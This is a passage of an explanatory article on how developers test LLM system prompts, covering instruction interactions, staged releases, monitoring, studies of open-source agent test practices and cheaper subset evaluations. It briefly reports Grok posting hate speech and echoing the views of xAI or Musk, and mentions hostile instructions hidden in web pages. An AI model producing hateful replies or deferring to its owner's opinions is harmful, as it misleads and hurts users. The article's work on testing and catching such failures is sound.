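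Anthropic says that the word limits hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", which suggests an interaction, though it doesn't name the other changes. In Grok's case, two of the three lines xAI blamed gave much the same instruction. If either had been enough to cause the full effect, deleting just one would not have changed the behaviour, and testing lines one at a time would have missed both. xAI must therefore have deleted lines in groups as well, or each line added something of its own.

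Experiments have found that ordinary instructions can interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 programming problems. With GPT-4o-mini, the combination of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency scored 73.2%, 12.2 points below the score predicted from the instructions' separate effects. All eight combinations of three instructions scored below the predicted level on that model. The newer GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern.

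The harm is smaller than it sounds. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% with none of the instructions, so combining them cancelled their individual gains and left the model about where it started. Jadhav and colleagues also ran each problem only once per prompt and used the same plain-prompt score in every prediction. If chance lowered that score by three points, all eight interactions would look six points worse than they were.

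Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026) give a clearer example in *PROMPT*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read charts of 61 letter Es and report which way each one pointed. With the full prompt, which included a rule for working out the direction, the model was 98.6% accurate. Deleting only the rule lowered accuracy to 50.1%, well below the 74.8% achieved with a minimal prompt, so the remaining instructions did harm without the rule they were written to accompany. From the ablation alone, one would conclude that the rule added 48.5 points, but the full prompt beat the minimal one by only 23.8.

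Prompts for model graders have the same problem. *PRISM* (2026) asked a model grader to give more or less weight to two qualities at once, for each of 15 pairs. The interactions were typically about a third as large as the main effects.

Since April, Anthropic has cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company had read records of its own staff's sessions and found requests that contained conflicting instructions about comments and documentation. It replaced a rule against most comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6 and reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents.

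"No measurable loss" covers only what the evaluations measure, as did the clean results before 16 April. When Willison (2026) asked in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* whether the team was completely confident that a change to the prompt improved the output, team member Cat Wu said it was not. The team was writing tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as telling them to go to sleep, which a test that grades only the finished code would miss. Each model now has its own system prompt, older models keep the long version, and a designated person must approve every edit.

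### Testing on real users

A staged release tests a new prompt on real inputs. The developer gives the prompt to a small share of users, such as 1%, and increases the share if no problems appear. Real inputs can include cases missing from the test suite, such as sessions left idle for an hour. If the developer chooses the users at random and keeps the others on the old prompt over the same days, comparing the two groups also separates the new prompt's effect from the effects of overlapping changes. A staged release of Claude Code's late-March change to idle sessions could have isolated the effect of the bug it introduced, even though the lower reasoning default was affecting both groups.

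Live inputs come without labels, so the developer must rely on indirect signs of quality, such as complaints, repeated requests or edits that users undo. Anthropic warns that these signals can be noisy and that comparing versions on live traffic can take days or weeks. If 70% of sessions normally end without a complaint or a repeated request, reliably detecting a fall to 67% would take about 3,800 sessions on each version. A popular product can collect that many quickly, but the result is useful only if the signal reflects the quality of the work.

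Another approach is to monitor what the system does. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it first. Counting such actions requires no judgement about whether the final code is good, so a developer can automate the count and run it every day. The audit did not separate the effect of the word limits from that of the other faults.

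Small releases often miss rare failures. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is seriously harmful and the product sends 200,000 replies a day. On the first day, a release to 1% of traffic has only an 18% chance of producing a harmful reply, and a release to 5% has a 63% chance. A full release would produce about 20 a day. At any release size, a person or program also has to notice the harmful replies.

Even one such reply may be unacceptable from a system that posts in public. The developer can first run the new prompt on copies of recent posts and grade the replies without publishing them. This method would have suited Grok, which constantly receives posts from hostile users. Testing a coding agent this way is harder, because each test needs a separate copy of the user's files for the agent to change.

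A program can also check every reply before it appears. According to a statement posted on Grok's account during the incident, xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. Such a filter limits the damage from faults that tests missed, but it also makes errors and needs testing like any other grader.

A prompt still needs monitoring after the immediate fault is fixed. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of two more problems a week later, both triggered by short, ordinary questions. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet and found a viral meme about its earlier behaviour. When asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk. xAI changed the prompt again and published the edit. Both questions now belong in Grok's regression suite, along with variants, since a fix for "What do you think?" may not work for "What's your view?"

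## How 478 open-source agent projects test their prompts

Most developers work in smaller teams than Anthropic and xAI, which have staff who can run evaluations and ablations on a system prompt. The code these developers publish is the best record of what they test. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the tests in 39 agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications that use such frameworks. Only about 1% of the tests targeted a prompt.

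### Counting the tests

The researchers searched GitHub for active Python projects with more than one contributor. A program then collected every function whose name began with "test_" from files whose names began the same way. It found 15,964 in the frameworks and 110,891 in the applications, not counting tests copied from the frameworks.

Hasan and colleagues drew random samples of 377 and 382 test functions and classified each by its testing method and the part of the agent it tested. Two researchers first labelled 15% of the samples independently. Their agreement on the part under test had a kappa of only 0.52, so a third researcher settled the disagreements before one of the first two labelled the rest.

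| Share of tests that | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Check tools and data handling | 30% | 39% |
| Check the language model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Check a prompt | about 1% | about 1% |
| Use DeepEval, a library of model graders | 0% | 1.1% |
| Fix the temperature or a similar setting | 0.5% | 0.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, tools and workflows receive over 70% of testing effort. In the detailed results, the share is 65% for frameworks and 76% for applications, and those totals also include tests of outputs, logs, time limits and security.

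The share of tests about prompts is low even allowing for chance. If four of the 377 framework tests were about prompts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 2.7%. The application sample has a more serious weakness, because ten projects contain about 70% of all application tests. Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, which preserves this imbalance, although they present it as a remedy. About 267 of the 382 sampled functions must have come from those ten projects, which leaves about 115 for the other 429 projects, so most applications contributed none.

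### What the repositories leave out

A count of test functions can understate how much testing a prompt gets. One function can run many cases, so a test of the online shop's prompt on 200 messages would count the same as a two-line check of a date. The researchers also gave each function only one label for the part it tested. A test that runs a whole agent and checks its answer exercises the prompt, but they could label it as a test of the output. None of the tests that used DeepEval counted as a prompt test.

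The search also missed evaluation scripts with other file names, and public repositories don't show private evaluations or queries that developers tried by hand.

On the other hand, the study left out the projects that test least. Hasan and colleagues excluded 705 of the 1,144 applications that passed the other filters because each had fewer than two test files under the naming rule.

Counting projects instead of tests gives a more favourable picture. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 popular agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them. About half (49.7%) had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected tools. The 49.7% figure is generous because a project counted if the files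 existed, whether or not anyone ran them. Only 5.1% of projects had tests for adversarial prompts, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page. The two studies are compatible if many projects have a few evaluations alongside hundreds of ordinary tests.

### What teams do instead

Surveys cover some of the work that repositories don't show. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of agents already in use or on trial. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used model graders, with some using both. Of the 20 systems the study examined in detail, 15 had no set of tasks with expected outputs. Their developers relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing versions on live users. These were mostly successful deployments whose teams agreed to talk, so ordinary practice may well be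 less careful.

*AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies, in which 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task and 25.9% had no explicit criteria. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of Microsoft teams in which only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in fields from healthcare to creative writing. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging its replies by feel. Some of these checks were quite orderly. For example, the developer of a writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, judged how natural the lines sounded, and recorded marks in a spreadsheet.

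In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners in Korea, including engineers, data scientists and product managers, who worked on systems such as banking chatbots and call summaries. They used two separate kinds of evaluation. For everyday edits, they looked at a handful of outputs. When a client or manager wanted numbers, they built a test set, labelled every output by hand and calculated scores. One team could manage a human review only about once a month. Test cases were often just a list in a shared document.

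Another team had three developers try about 100 queries in a session of an hour or two, and adopted the system prompt if the results looked good. That is a reasonable amount of testing, because if a prompt fails on 5% of inputs, 100 varied queries will almost certainly produce at least one failure. But unless the team saves the queries and its verdicts, it can't repeat the test after the next edit.

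### A tool that builds the test set during editing

Lee and Kahng built a tool that collects test cases as the developer works. It generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly. When the developer marks a reply as wrong, the tool asks why, generates three similar inputs to see whether the fault recurs, and suggests a revised prompt. It adds every labelled case to the test set and reruns the whole set after each revision. A model grades the replies, using the developer's earlier labels as examples.

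Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists used the tool to write a prompt for moderating online comments, and wrote another in a plain editor, with ten minutes for each. They built test sets averaging 14.2 cases with the tool and 7.9 without it. Each person then labelled 20 real comments. The results from prompts written with the tool matched these labels better, with an average F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.56 for those written without it (p = 0.024).

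The growing test set may not explain all of the difference, because the plain editor also lacked the suggested revisions. People also labelled the comments after using the tool, so its examples could have changed their criteria. A simulation with fixed moderation rules avoids the second problem. In it, one round of revision raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2% with the full method, but only to 42.8% without the reasons and similar inputs, so those two steps seem to help.

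### Why prompts get so few tests

The price of running tests is a better explanation for agents, where a single task can take dozens of requests, than for prompts that return a label or a fixed format, whose outputs can be graded with a line of code. Hasan and colleagues cite a figure of nearly $79 per 1,000 outputs when a leading reasoning model is the grader. At that price, grading the shop's 600 outputs would cost about $47 for every revision, but the shop can use a line of code instead.

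Labour probably matters more. Two of the teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies spent months collecting and labelling data. In other cases, teams learn the right answer late. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for instance, may get feedback only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

Unstable results also discourage testing, since programmers expect a test to give the same result every time. Hasan and colleagues point to framework developers who replace the model with a stand-in that returns fixed replies. This makes the test repeatable, but the prompt never reaches a model. They recommend setting the temperature to zero when looking for bugs. Running the test several times and requiring a set share of passes would deal with the variation more directly, so testing is still possible, though harder.

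Many teams also lack an agreed specification. Thirteen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining what to measure or what counted as good. One team settled on measuring whether the customer's documents supported the answers, partly because its members objected to that criterion least. But about three quarters of the companies in *AlphaEval* did have explicit criteria, so the lack of a specification can't be the whole explanation.

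The most common complaint in those interviews, from 17 of the 19, was that results didn't show what to fix. A low score could come from the prompt, the model or the retrieved documents. One interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and the best answer was that it would watch for trends. A team that expects results like this has little reason to run the test.

Lee and Kahng emphasise speed because a developer can edit a prompt in seconds but needs much longer to evaluate it. Repository studies offer some support, with *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) finding that developers mostly change prompts while adding features, and less often while fixing bugs or tidying code. A new feature needs new test cases, but the old ones still apply when a prompt is only reworded, because the requirements haven't changed.

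Many prompts also lack basic maintenance. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) found spelling errors in 55.2% of prompts and duplicate prompts within 12 of 92 repositories. A developer who fixes one copy can easily miss the others.

None of these studies measured how much each reason contributes, but the interviews suggest that deciding which outputs are correct and working out what went wrong are bigger obstacles than the price of a run.

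### Running only some of the cases

If running the full test suite is too expensive, a developer can run part of it. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) used published results from ten agent benchmarks to test 14 ways of choosing which tasks to include. All 14 choose tasks without running the agent. The table shows the median error, in percentage points, when the success rate on 20% of the tasks is used to estimate the rate on all of them.

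| Benchmark | Tasks | Random choice | Spread over categories | Unlike those already chosen | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 500 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 240 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 26.5 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 29.3 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

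The second method sorts tasks into groups by features such as the project they come from and the length of the text, then takes one from each group in turn. It had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. That result is better than typical, and on the programming problems the method did much worse than random choice. The third method picks each new task to be as different as possible from those already chosen. It seems safer, because it beat random choice on seven benchmarks and was never more than 0.3 points worse. Random choice is still a sensible default for anyone who doesn't want to build a selection method.

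Choosing the tasks that a language model judges hardest is useful for finding things to fix, but it underestimates the agent's success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks chosen this way exposed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27 for a random 100, so an agent that succeeds 73% of the time would appear to succeed 47% of the time. Test sets from Lee and Kahng's tool have the same bias because the tool looks for difficult inputs.

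A subset also makes it harder to compare two prompts. With 100 cases instead of 500, the smallest difference a paired test could reliably detect between the shop's two prompts would rise from about 4.6 points to about 10. A developer could run a subset after each small edit and the full suite overnight or before a release.

*CASPER* (2026) describes another approach, which prioritizes tests according to what the developer changed. The approach is riskier for prompts than for ordinary code, because editing a prompt can change the replies to unrelated inputs.

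### When an informal check is enough

One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees thought evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". Someone who writes a prompt to shorten their own email, then reads and edits the result before sending it, doesn't need a test set. They check the only output that matters, and they lose only a minute if it's bad. The same is true of anyone who uses a prompt once and can recognise a wrong answer. Someone who asks for a legal precedent and can't tell whether the case exists needs to look it up, because testing the prompt on other questions wouldn't show whether that case is real.

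Informal checks become inadequate once nobody reads every output. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, a check of ten replies will find no failures about 60% of the time. Mistakes can also cause harm even when a person reads the reply. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) discusses an assistant that answers staff questions about software for clinical research. The assistant gives no medical advice, but a wrong date range for a patient's visit could still lead staff to break the trial's protocol. Zhou recommends separate tests for each kind of risk, including private data and advice outside the assistant's role.

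Many prompts start out informal and end up in regular use. A developer can prepare by saving each input they try, with a note of whether the reply was acceptable and why. By the time other people depend on the prompt, the first few dozen test cases will already exist.
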